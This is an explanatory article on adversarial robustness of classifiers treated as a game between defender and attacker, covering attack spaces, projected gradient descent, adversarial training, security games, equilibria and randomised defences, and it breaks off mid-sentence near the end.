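# Adversarial robustness as a game between defender and attacker, from one attack to many

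## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it mean to call defence a game?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Spammers were already rewording emails in the early 2000s to get past learned filters. The subject grew into a large field after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a good image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change to its pixels that a person would usually not notice. The defender trains and deploys the model, and the attacker alters the inputs.

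A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat". Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores the classifier on an input whose true label is $y$. The score is low if the classifier gives $y$ a high probability and high if it favours another label. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small over a set of labelled examples.

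An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, but note that recent papers have often used a narrower one, in which the attacker slightly changes an input that the model would otherwise label correctly. The narrow definition is easier to state mathematically because it starts from a given $x$ and limits how far the attacker may move it.

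### What the attacker may change

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the attacker's options with an attack space $T$. For each input $x$, $T(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may put in its place. An attack space has a type, which is the kind of change, and a strength, which is its permitted size. One of their examples is

$$T(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_2 \le 0.5\},$$

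where the type is $\ell_2$-bounded noise and the strength is 0.5. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. The literature mostly uses these:

- $\ell_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes. It works like a fixed sum of money that the attacker can spend on a handful of pixels or scatter over thousands.
- $\ell_2$ is straight-line distance, so the permitted images fill a round ball with the original at its centre.
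- $\ell_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change. Every pixel may move, none by more than the limit, and the permitted images fill a box.

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives the $\ell_\infty$ limits from one influential set of experiments. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the limit was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

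Norms are convenient but match human vision poorly. Hardly anyone notices when an image shifts sideways by one pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images this is a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm. Small spatial shifts are therefore a separate type of attack, and a defence against small $\ell_\infty$ noise does not necessarily protect against them.

### Measuring and training for robustness

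The ideal attack is the member of $T(x)$ that gives the model the highest loss. Finding it exactly is infeasible in practice, so attackers run an attack procedure, an algorithm that searches the attack space and may miss the worst point. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the $\ell_\infty$ case one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{T(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

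The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, pixel by pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The procedure moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the attack space if it has strayed outside. The attacker repeats this many times, often from several random starting points. (The procedure climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

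Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and robust error is the share it gets wrong after the attack. If the attack is ideal and uses error itself as the loss, robust error is at least as high as clean error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. A weak attack procedure makes robust error look lower than it is. This has happened often. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported.

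Adversarial training means attacking the training examples and then training on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD and trained their networks on the altered inputs it produced. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks of 2017 kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, so the robust error was roughly 11% and 54%, as far as those attacks could measure it.

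### Two meanings of "game"

In that formula, the defender minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises, so it is natural to call the problem a game. But "game" has two technical meanings here, and they apply to different questions.

In cryptography, a security game is a list of moves and a condition that determines who wins. The rules fix what the attacker sees, what the attacker may ask for, and the order of moves. A scheme is secure if no attacker who follows the rules can win more often than the definition allows. The game involves no payoffs or equilibrium. Keeler and Smyth (2026), for example, define ballot secrecy for electronic elections this way in *Secrecy and Verifiability*.

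Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply this format to image classifiers. The defender trains a model. The attacker alters an image, using whatever information the rules allow, and a detector inspects the result. The detector stands in for a human reviewer, though in practice it is often a limit on an $\ell_p$ norm. If the detector flags the image, the game returns 0 and the attacker loses. Otherwise the model labels the image, and the game returns 1 if the label is wrong (or, when the attacker wants a specific wrong label, if the model gives that label). The average result over many plays is the attack success rate.

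Small differences in the winning condition change what counts as robust. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) uses a main definition in which the attacker wins if the altered input lies within a set distance of the original and the model's label differs from the original's true label. The paper also gives an alternative that compares the model's label with the altered input's true label. If the set distance is large enough for the attacker to turn a 3 into a genuine 8, and the model labels it "8", the attacker wins under the main definition but loses under the alternative.

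In game theory, each player has a set of strategies, and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff. Game theorists study what the players will do if both choose well. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so one number per combination gives both payoffs. The adversarial training formula can be read as a zero-sum game in which the loss is the attacker's payoff and the defender moves first. Game theorists call a game a Stackelberg game when one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying.

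Papers on robustness use both meanings, often without saying which. Mądry and colleagues present their formula as robust optimization, a tradition they trace to Wald, while *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) calls the same formula a "min-max game". In *BEARD* (2024), a robustness benchmark, the "adversarial game framework" is essentially a winning condition. The defender wins if the attack success rate stays below one threshold and the attack time stays above another. An earlier version of the text by Dai and colleagues, *Position Paper* (2024), introduces the adversarial game with one citation to seven works, which include a plain list of moves and several studies of equilibria.

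This matters because a theorem about equilibria does not settle who wins a security game, and winning a security game does not show that the defender has found the best available defence. Many defence papers also do not state the rules of their game clearly, so Gilmer and colleagues had to infer the common rules of well over fifty papers from evaluation protocols and informal descriptions.

### Two classifiers, two attacks

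A small zero-sum game shows what payoffs add. The defender chooses between two classifiers, and the attacker chooses between two attacks. The entries in the payoff table are hypothetical robust errors, which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the defender commits to one classifier and the attacker sees which, the attacker uses attack B against classifier 1 and attack A against classifier 2, so the error is 0.6 either way. This is the minimax value over single classifiers, found by taking the largest entry in each row and choosing the smallest of these. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the classifier that does better against that attack, and the error is only 0.2.

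So the player who moves second has the advantage. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about real systems. If an attacker fixes a method without reference to the model, the defender has a stable supply of altered inputs to train on. Research on defences usually assumes the harder case, in which the defender moves first.

If the two sides take turns, they never settle on a fixed choice. When the defender uses classifier 1, the attacker uses attack B. The defender then switches to classifier 2, the attacker switches to attack A, and the defender goes back to classifier 1, so the cycle repeats.

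A mixed strategy stops the chase. It is a probability distribution over moves, from which a player draws at random. Let the defender use classifier 1 with probability $p$. The expected error is

$$0.2p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.4p \quad \text{under attack A},$$
$$0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4p \quad \text{under attack B}.$$

Raising $p$ lowers the error against A and raises the error against B by the same amount. The larger of the two errors is therefore smallest when they are equal, at $p = 1/2$, where both are 0.4. Similarly, an attacker who chooses between A and B with a fair coin toss causes an error of 0.4 whichever classifier the defender uses.

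The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The value of the game is 0.4, since the defender can keep the expected error from rising above 0.4 and the attacker can keep it from falling below. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has such a value if both players can randomise.

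The improvement from 0.6 to 0.4 requires the attacker to choose an attack before learning how the coin fell, though the attacker may know the odds. An attacker who can find out which classifier is running before choosing gets 0.6 again.

Adding a threshold turns the table into a security game. If the defender wins when the expected error is at most 0.5, a defender who randomises wins and one who commits to a single classifier loses. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, both lose, even though the defender who randomises still has the lower expected error.

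### Spam filters and the first games

Researchers applied game theory to adversarial attacks well before the work on image classifiers. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game with payoffs, and *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) credits them with the first method for making a detection system robust. In their model, the spammer gains from each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change to it. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses heavily when the filter blocks legitimate mail. One side's gains do not equal the other's losses, so the game is not zero-sum. Their theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium only in a special case, where each change to a message either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. They expected the general problem to be intractable, so they let the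 players take turns instead, starting from a naive Bayes filter, which scores a message word by word. On a collection with 481 spam messages, and with the mildest of their penalties for blocking legitimate mail, that filter missed 94. Once the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words per message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate these additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

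That last figure somewhat overstates the defender's advantage, because the filter's owner knew the spammer's costs and correctly assumed that the spammer would play the best reply to the old filter. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) criticises most game-theoretic work on adversarial classification for the same reason, since it relies on common knowledge that players in a security setting do not have. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, it never reached an equilibrium. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again. The filter's utility alternated between two values, much like the cycle in the two-by-two table.

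The other kind of game came from Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for altering the test data. The defender then trains the model, and its predictions are compared with the true labels. Huang and colleagues attach no payoffs to these moves. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. An attacker who leaves the training data alone needs only the test-time procedure. Dai and colleagues adapted this case into their game for a single attack, adding an attack space and the error thresholds that decide who wins.

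## How is robustness against a single attack written as a game?

The single-attack game of Dai and colleagues has one attack space $T$, and both sides know it. The game has five steps.

1. The defender chooses a defence algorithm $\mathcal{A}_T$, a recipe that turns training data into a model. The recipe may use everything about $T$, including its strength.
2. The attacker chooses an attack procedure $\tilde P_T$. The procedure takes an input, its true label and a model, and returns an altered input from $T(x)$. The attacker may study the defence algorithm before choosing.
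3. The defender runs the algorithm on the training data and obtains a model $M$.
4. The defender deploys $M$. For each test input $x$ with label $y$, the model has to classify $\tilde P_T(x,y,M)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores its answer.
5. The defender wins if, with high probability, both of these hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(M(\tilde P_T(x,y,M)),y)\big]\le\delta_r, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(M(x),y)\big]\le\delta_c.$$

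If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the first average is robust error and the second is clean error. The thresholds $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the highest errors acceptable for the application. The words "with high probability" are needed because training uses a random sample of data, so even a good algorithm will occasionally produce a poor model.

The attacker chooses a procedure before the model $M$ is trained. The procedure takes $M$ as one of its inputs and runs after training, so the attack can depend on the trained model.

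The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows why there are two thresholds. Its robust error was about 54%. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021, *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*). With $\delta_r = 0.55$ and $\delta_c = 0.15$, the defender wins. If the application can tolerate only 10% clean error, the defender loses even without an attack, because the network's clean error is 12.7%.

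### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, half equal to 0 with label 0 and half equal to 1 with label 1. A threshold classifier outputs 1 for numbers above its threshold and 0 for the rest. The attacker may move each number by at most $r$, so $T(x)$ is the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$.

With $r = 0.3$, the attacker can move the zeros up to 0.3 and the ones down to 0.7. A threshold at 0.5 still separates them, so its robust error is 0.

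With $r = 0.6$, the attacker can move the zeros as high as 0.6 and the ones as low as 0.4, so the two intervals overlap and both contain 0.5. If the classifier labels 0.5 as 0, the attacker moves all the ones there and the classifier misclassifies them all. If it labels 0.5 as 1, the attacker does the same with the zeros. Either way, at least half the inputs are misclassified. The same argument applies to any classifier, not just a threshold, so a neural network of any size also has robust error of at least 0.5.

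Some classifiers do worse than that, and among those that reach 0.5 the clean error still varies:

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The threshold at 0.5 misclassifies every input under attack, because the attacker moves the zeros to 0.6 and the ones to 0.4. The threshold at 0.7 misclassifies the ones under attack but still classifies the zeros correctly. If $\delta_r = 0.5$ and $\delta_c = 0.1$, the defender wins only with the threshold at 0.7.

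The clean condition matters here because it is stricter than the robust one. Robust error under an ideal attack is never below clean error, so a $\delta_c$ at or above $\delta_r$ would add no further constraint.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing as moves

Dai and colleagues split a defence algorithm into two parts, $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{test}} \circ \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The training part produces a model from data. The test-time part takes that model and may wrap it in further processing.

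Adversarial training defends the model only during training. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ might train on PGD attacks with $\ell_2$ radius 0.5, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{test}}$ returns the model unchanged. PGD can then appear twice in the game, in the defender's training procedure and in the attacker's procedure in step 2. The two need not match, and the attacker has good reason to use more steps or a different search method.

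Randomised smoothing uses both parts. The defender trains on examples with Gaussian noise added, and at test time the wrapper adds fresh noise to each input before the model sees it: $(\mathcal{A}_{\text{test}}(M))(x) = M(x+\epsilon)$. In practice the defender classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. A small move by the attacker barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so if the most common answer leads by a large enough margin, no move within an $\ell_2$ distance that the defender can calculate will change it. The share of test inputs that are misclassified or lack such a guarantee is the certified error, which is an upper bound on the robust error in step 5.

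### Winning against a weak search

The bound matters because of a weakness in the definition. The ideal attack is

$$P_T(x,y,M) = \arg\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(M(x'),y),$$

but the win condition uses the attack procedure $\tilde P_T$. If the procedure searches badly, the defender can win with a model that is not robust at all.

This can easily happen on the line. With $r = 0.6$ and the threshold at 0.5, the true robust error is 1. Suppose the attack procedure tries a single random point in the permitted interval, which has length 1.2. For an input at 0, only points between 0.5 and 0.6 cause a mistake, so the attack succeeds with probability $0.1/1.2$, or about 8%. The probability is the same for an input at 1. The measured error is therefore about 8%, and with $\delta_r = 0.1$ the defender wins, even though no classifier has a true robust error below 0.5. Ten independent tries per input would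 raise the measured error to about 58%, and fifty to about 99%.

PGD can do even worse than the random guess. The loss of a threshold classifier is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. The gradient at 0 and at 1 is therefore zero, so PGD never moves if it starts from the original input. The measured robust error is then 0, even though an attacker who tried both ends of the interval would have found a mistake on every input.

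Results from a real network call for similar caution. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, trained a fairly simple network that labelled 99% of MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction of the gradient's signs. The measured robust error was therefore 38%, so at $\delta_r = 0.4$ the defender would win the robust half of the game with this undefended network. A longer search within the same limit might find many more errors.

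The measured error can underestimate the error under the ideal attack but cannot overestimate it, because everything the procedure returns lies in $T(x)$. A defender that does badly in this test would therefore do at least as badly against the ideal attack, but a good result establishes robustness only against the procedure used.

A competent attacker would rarely give the defender such a win, because step 2 lets the attacker study the defence and choose a procedure to suit it. The problem arises when researchers play the attacker themselves and use a standard procedure. The win condition could instead specify the ideal attack, as Dai and colleagues do in their formulas for error over several attacks, but then nobody could run the test exactly on a large network. It could also require the defender to win against every procedure within a given computing budget, as is the practice in cryptography,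 but this is much harder to establish. A certified error below $\delta_r$ avoids the problem because it holds whatever procedure the attacker runs. On the line with $r = 0.3$, the fact that the two intervals do not meet is already a certificate.

### The zero-sum version

To turn the security game into a zero-sum game, drop the thresholds and treat the expected loss as a payoff. The defender chooses parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses a rule $a$ that assigns to each labelled input an altered version $a(x,y)$ in $T(x)$. The payoff to the attacker is

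$$\varphi(\theta,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,a(x,y),y)\big],$$

and the defender, moving first, solves $\min_\theta \max_a \varphi(\theta,a)$. The attacker can choose separately for each input, so the best rule takes the worst point in every $T(x)$. The maximum therefore moves inside the expectation, and the result is the adversarial training formula of Mądry and colleagues.

The conversion to a zero-sum game discards the clean error. On the line with $r = 0.6$, the threshold at 0.7 and the classifier that always answers 0 both have robust error 0.5, so they score the same in the game, although the second is useless on ordinary inputs. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, report a similar case in a small CIFAR-10 network. They trained it adversarially, then retrained it on unaltered images while letting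 its parameters change by at most 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 40.1%.

A common remedy is to add the clean loss $\varphi_0(\theta)$ to the payoff with a weight $\lambda > 0$. Gao and colleagues show what this does. Let $\varphi_s(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss of a network, $\theta_s$ the network that minimises it, and $\theta_t$ the network that minimises $\varphi_s + \lambda\varphi_0$. Then

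$$\varphi_s(\theta_s) \le \varphi_s(\theta_t), \qquad \varphi_s(\theta_t)+\lambda\varphi_0(\theta_t) \le \varphi_s(\theta_s)+\lambda\varphi_0(\theta_s).$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves $\varphi_0(\theta_t) \le \varphi_0(\theta_s)$, so the new network is at least as good on clean inputs but no better under attack. This holds for any data, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off will be, and choosing $\lambda$ states a requirement less directly than choosing $\delta_c$.

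### Who moves first

For any payoff, the player who moves second does at least as well as if the order were reversed. Pick any $\theta$ and any $a$. Then

$$\min_{\theta'} \varphi(\theta',a) \;\le\; \varphi(\theta,a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} \varphi(\theta,a').$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$ and the right side does not depend on $a$. So the attacker can choose the $a$ that makes the left side largest, the defender can choose the $\theta$ that makes the right side smallest, and the inequality still holds:

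$$\max_a \min_\theta \varphi(\theta,a) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_a \varphi(\theta,a).$$

In the earlier table of two classifiers and two attacks, the two sides were 0.2 and 0.6, but they can also be equal. On the line with $r = 0.6$, an attacker who must commit first moves every point to 0.5, where no classifier can tell the classes apart. The error is 0.5 whichever player moves first.

Gao and colleagues compare three orders of play for networks of a fixed structure on a finite data set. The defender's loss is highest when the defender moves first and lowest when the attacker moves first. When both move at once and may randomise, the loss falls between these two values or equals one of them.

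Their main theorem covers the case where the defender moves first. They fix the width and depth of the network, restrict every parameter to the range from $-E$ to $E$, assume a continuous loss, and let the attacker move inputs within a norm ball. Under these assumptions, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, and the defender's network in that equilibrium solves the adversarial training problem. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum and minimum, so the attacker has a best reply to each network and the defender has a best choice among the permitted networks.

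The theorem needs the limit on the parameters. Consider the line with $r = 0.3$ and a classifier that scores inputs by $w(x-0.5)$, trained with the logistic loss. The worst altered input is 0.2 from the threshold, so the worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.2w})$. This loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so it has no minimum. If $w$ is capped, the loss is smallest when $w$ equals the cap.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the defender might well prefer a different network if the altered inputs stayed fixed. The theorem also does not show how to find the best network, and training by gradient descent may not find it.

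Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim for the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. They say the equilibrium network under this loss has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. It is hard to see why this should hold in general, since a network can have a lower average margin loss and still make more errors. For example, losses of $-3$ and $1$ on two inputs average $-1$ with one error, while losses of $-0.5$ and $-0.5$ average $-0.5$ with no errors.

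The realistic order of play depends on what each side can see. Rios Insua and colleagues match the defender-first game to white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the model. They think attackers almost never know this much, except perhaps insiders. But defender-first play is still a cautious approximation, because a deployed model stays in place while attackers probe it, and they can learn a good deal from its behaviour. Fraudsters, for instance, may learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones.

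Simultaneous play can model black-box attacks, where the attacker knows neither the data nor the algorithm. It fits an attacker who has to prepare everything in advance, but it fits less well if the attacker can send the model thousands of queries, because each answer reveals something about the defender's move. Grey-box attacks are an intermediate case in which the defender moves first but keeps something private. For example, the attacker may know the training data but have no access to the trained model.

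The attacker moves first when the altered inputs are in circulation before the defender trains. In the version Gao and colleagues analyse, the attacker fixes one altered data set, and the defender then picks a network of a given structure. The attacker chooses the data set to do as much damage as possible to whichever network the defender picks.

Much of the older work on simultaneous games does not assume that the two sides have exactly opposite goals. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied Nash prediction games, which Rios Insua and colleagues summarise. The defender chooses the parameters of a predictive model, and the attacker chooses a transformation of the data. Each has a separate cost function, and neither sees the other's choice. Brückner and colleagues gave conditions under which particular classes of these games have a unique Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness is useful in practice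 because, if there are two equilibria, the defender may play one while the attacker plays the other, and then neither is playing a best reply to the other's choice.

In an earlier model by Brückner and Scheffer (2011), the defender moves first instead. The defender then has to solve an optimization problem that contains another one, and Brückner and Scheffer considered only simple cases that they could solve analytically.

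### Attackers with costs

In step 4 the attacker alters every test input and pays nothing for it. Samsinger and colleagues object that most papers evaluate defences on inputs that are either all altered or all clean, and they build a game for the cases in between. The attacker controls at most a fraction $r_{\max}$ of the inputs. Each attempt costs $O$, a success brings in $R_+$, and a failure costs $R_-$. If attacks succeed with probability $s$, attacking pays when

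$$sR_+ - (1-s)R_- - O > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{O+R_-}{R_+ + R_-}.$$

If a success is worth 10 and both an attempt and a failure cost 1, the attacker needs a success rate above $2/11$, or about 18%. A network with 54% robust error would not deter an attacker with these payoffs. Samsinger and colleagues expect the real threshold to be close to zero, because attempts are cheap and rarely punished by law, so they assume that the attacker will alter as many inputs as possible.

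The defender in their main case chooses between an ordinary model and a defended one. The ordinary model has higher clean accuracy, by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$, and the defended model has higher robust accuracy, by $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$. If a fraction $\rho$ of inputs are altered, the ordinary model gets more answers right as long as $(1-\rho)\Delta_{\text{acc}} > \rho\,\Delta_{\text{rob}}$. So when the two models cost the same to run, defending does not pay if

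$$r_{\max} \le \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}.$$

The break-even point was about 17% for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and about 10% for a 2019 form of adversarial training that needs less compute. The recommended setting for the 2019 method was the best choice only when more than roughly 30% of inputs were altered. These models are old, and current ones would have different break-even points. Samsinger and colleagues think the share of altered inputs could realistically be as low as 1%, far below both break-even points.

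That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a mistake on an altered input harms the defender no more than a mistake on a clean one. An attacker has probably picked the inputs where a mistake is especially harmful. If such a mistake is ten times as harmful, $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is multiplied by ten in the formula, and the break-even point for the Mądry network drops from 17% to about 2%.

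### Attackers with unknown aims

To work out the attacker's best reply, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. The zero-sum game assumes that the attacker wants to maximize the loss, but real attackers are often more selective. When Rios Insua and colleagues let a spammer add one innocent-looking word to each spam message, the share of spam their filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. The share of legitimate mail the filter blocked did not change, because the spammer had no interest in altering those messages.

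The best defence can change completely with the kind of error the attacker wants to cause. On the line with $r = 0.6$, let 0 stand for legitimate mail and 1 for spam. An attacker who only wants to get spam through can move points from 1 down to 0.4, so a threshold at 0.3 makes no errors. If the attacker only wants legitimate mail blocked, a threshold at 0.7 makes no errors. Each threshold has an error of 0.5 against the other kind of attacker. If the defender assigns probability $q$ to facing the spammer, the expected error is $0.5(1-q)$ with the lower threshold and $0.5q$ with the higher one. At $q = 0.9$ the lower threshold has an expected error of 0.05, whereas no single threshold can guarantee an error below 0.5 against both attackers.

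Rios Insua and colleagues propose a general method of this kind, which they call adversarial risk analysis. The defender writes down a probability distribution over the attacker's possible utilities and beliefs. For a given defence $d$, the defender draws one attacker from that distribution and computes this attacker's best attack. Repeating the draw many times gives an estimate of $p_D(a \mid d)$, the probability that attack $a$ follows defence $d$. The defender then picks

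$$d^* = \arg\max_d \int \psi_D(a,d)\, p_D(a \mid d)\, da,$$

where $\psi_D(a,d)$ is the defender's expected utility when defence $d$ meets attack $a$. The result need not be a Nash equilibrium.

An older method in game theory, due to John Harsanyi, handles private aims by giving each player a hidden type and assuming that everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in security. Their method needs only the defender's beliefs, but its advantage depends on how accurate those beliefs are. In the line example, a defender who is 90% sure of facing a spammer and is wrong has an error of 0.5.

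The method is harder to apply when the attacker and defender move simultaneously. The attacker has to guess the defence without seeing it, so the defender has to estimate that guess, which in turn depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at the level where the defender has no more information, and use a non-informative distribution there.

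## Does the single-attack game have an equilibrium, and does randomising help the defender?

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many moves, but in the single-attack game the defender can choose among infinitely many networks and the attacker among infinitely many altered inputs. Researchers have since proved several equilibrium results for this game that seem to conflict. Some show that a randomised classifier beats any deterministic one (one that always gives the same label to the same input), while others show that a deterministic classifier can always do just as well.

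In all of these results, as in the two-by-two table, the attacker may know the odds but has to choose before the draw. A Nash equilibrium is pure if neither side randomises and mixed if they may.

### An attacker who pays for each change

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a game with two labels, 1 and −1. The defender may use any classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function. The attacker may move each input by at most $r$ in $\ell_2$ distance, in a direction that can depend on the label. The paper also assumes that inputs with either label can occur anywhere in the input space, even if only rarely.

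This game can have a pure equilibrium, but they regard it as pathological. Suppose the inputs with each label form a bell curve on a line, and the defender puts the boundary halfway between the two peaks. The attacker moves every input as far towards the boundary as the limit allows. This brings the curves closer together, but the best boundary is still halfway between them, so neither side can gain by changing. The attacker moves many inputs for no reason, since most start too far from the boundary to cross it.

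To rule this out, they penalise the attacker for changing inputs. The attacker's payoff becomes the error minus $\lambda\Omega$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. When $\Omega$ is the share moved, the attacker's best reply is to push every input it can across the boundary and leave the rest unchanged.

With either penalty, the game has no pure equilibrium. When the penalty is on the share of inputs moved, the attacker moves every input with true label 1 out of the strip that the defender labels 1 and that lies within $r$ of the boundary. Some inputs with true label −1 remain in the strip, because the defender already misclassifies them and the attacker has no reason to move them. The defender's best reply is therefore to relabel the strip −1. The old attack is then no longer the attacker's best reply, so both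 sides keep changing strategy, as they did in the two-by-two table.

Pinot and colleagues prove that no classifier and attack are best replies to each other. They conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack, but this goes further than their theorem. A defender who has to move first may still have a best classifier to choose.

Their second theorem concerns mixtures. Take any classifier $h_1$, let the attacker make a best reply to it, and let $h_2$ be the defender's best reply to that attack. The defender then uses $h_1$ with probability $q$ and $h_2$ otherwise. If the charge is for the share of inputs moved, the mixture gives the attacker a strictly lower payoff than $h_1$ does for every $q$ with

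$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda) < q < 1.$$

An attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-q$. When $q > 1-\lambda$, this is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so the attack is not worth making. The other condition, $q > \lambda$, limits the damage from $h_2$'s mistakes on unaltered inputs near the old boundary. The old attacks on $h_1$ succeed only with probability $q$.

The guarantee therefore shrinks with the charge $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the theorem requires the defender to use $h_2$ less than 5% of the time, and the attacker's payoff on any input falls by less than 0.05. At $\lambda = 0$, no value of $q$ satisfies the condition. If the charge is close to zero in practice, as Samsinger and colleagues expect, the theorem guarantees very little.

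### Letting both sides randomise

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty on the attacker and lets both sides randomise. In its opening example, half the data are at 0 with label −1, a quarter are at −1 with label 1, and a quarter are at 1 with label 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ outputs 1 for inputs below −½, and classifier $f_2$ outputs 1 for inputs above ½. Each outputs −1 for all other inputs.

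Each classifier alone has a robust error of 1. Against $f_1$, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and the inputs at −1 to 0. The attacker doesn't need to move the inputs at 1 because $f_1$ already misclassifies them. The attack on $f_2$ is the mirror image.

Suppose the defender picks one of the two with a fair coin toss. The attacker can move an input from 0 to the left, which fools only $f_1$, or to the right, which fools only $f_2$, so half of these attacks fail. The inputs at −1 and 1 are still lost, because both classifiers answer −1 at 0. The robust error is

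$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac34.$$

The attacker also has to randomise if the defender can respond. If the attacker always moves the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender can switch to $f_1$ and reduce the error to ½. If the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose left or right, the error stays at ¾ with either classifier. The two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium, as long as $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the defender's only options.

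In the general game the defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of altered data. Let $\mathcal{A}_r(P)$ be the set of all distributions that the attacker can produce from the true distribution $P$ by moving each input at most $r$ and leaving its label alone. The attacker may send identical inputs to different places. Meunier and colleagues prove that

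$$\inf_{\mu}\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}_r(P)} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big] \;=\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}_r(P)}\;\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ is drawn from $\mu$ and $(x,y)$ from $Q$. The difference between the two sides is called the duality gap, and here it is zero. If both sides may randomise, it therefore does not matter which of them has to announce a strategy first.

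The theorem makes these assumptions:

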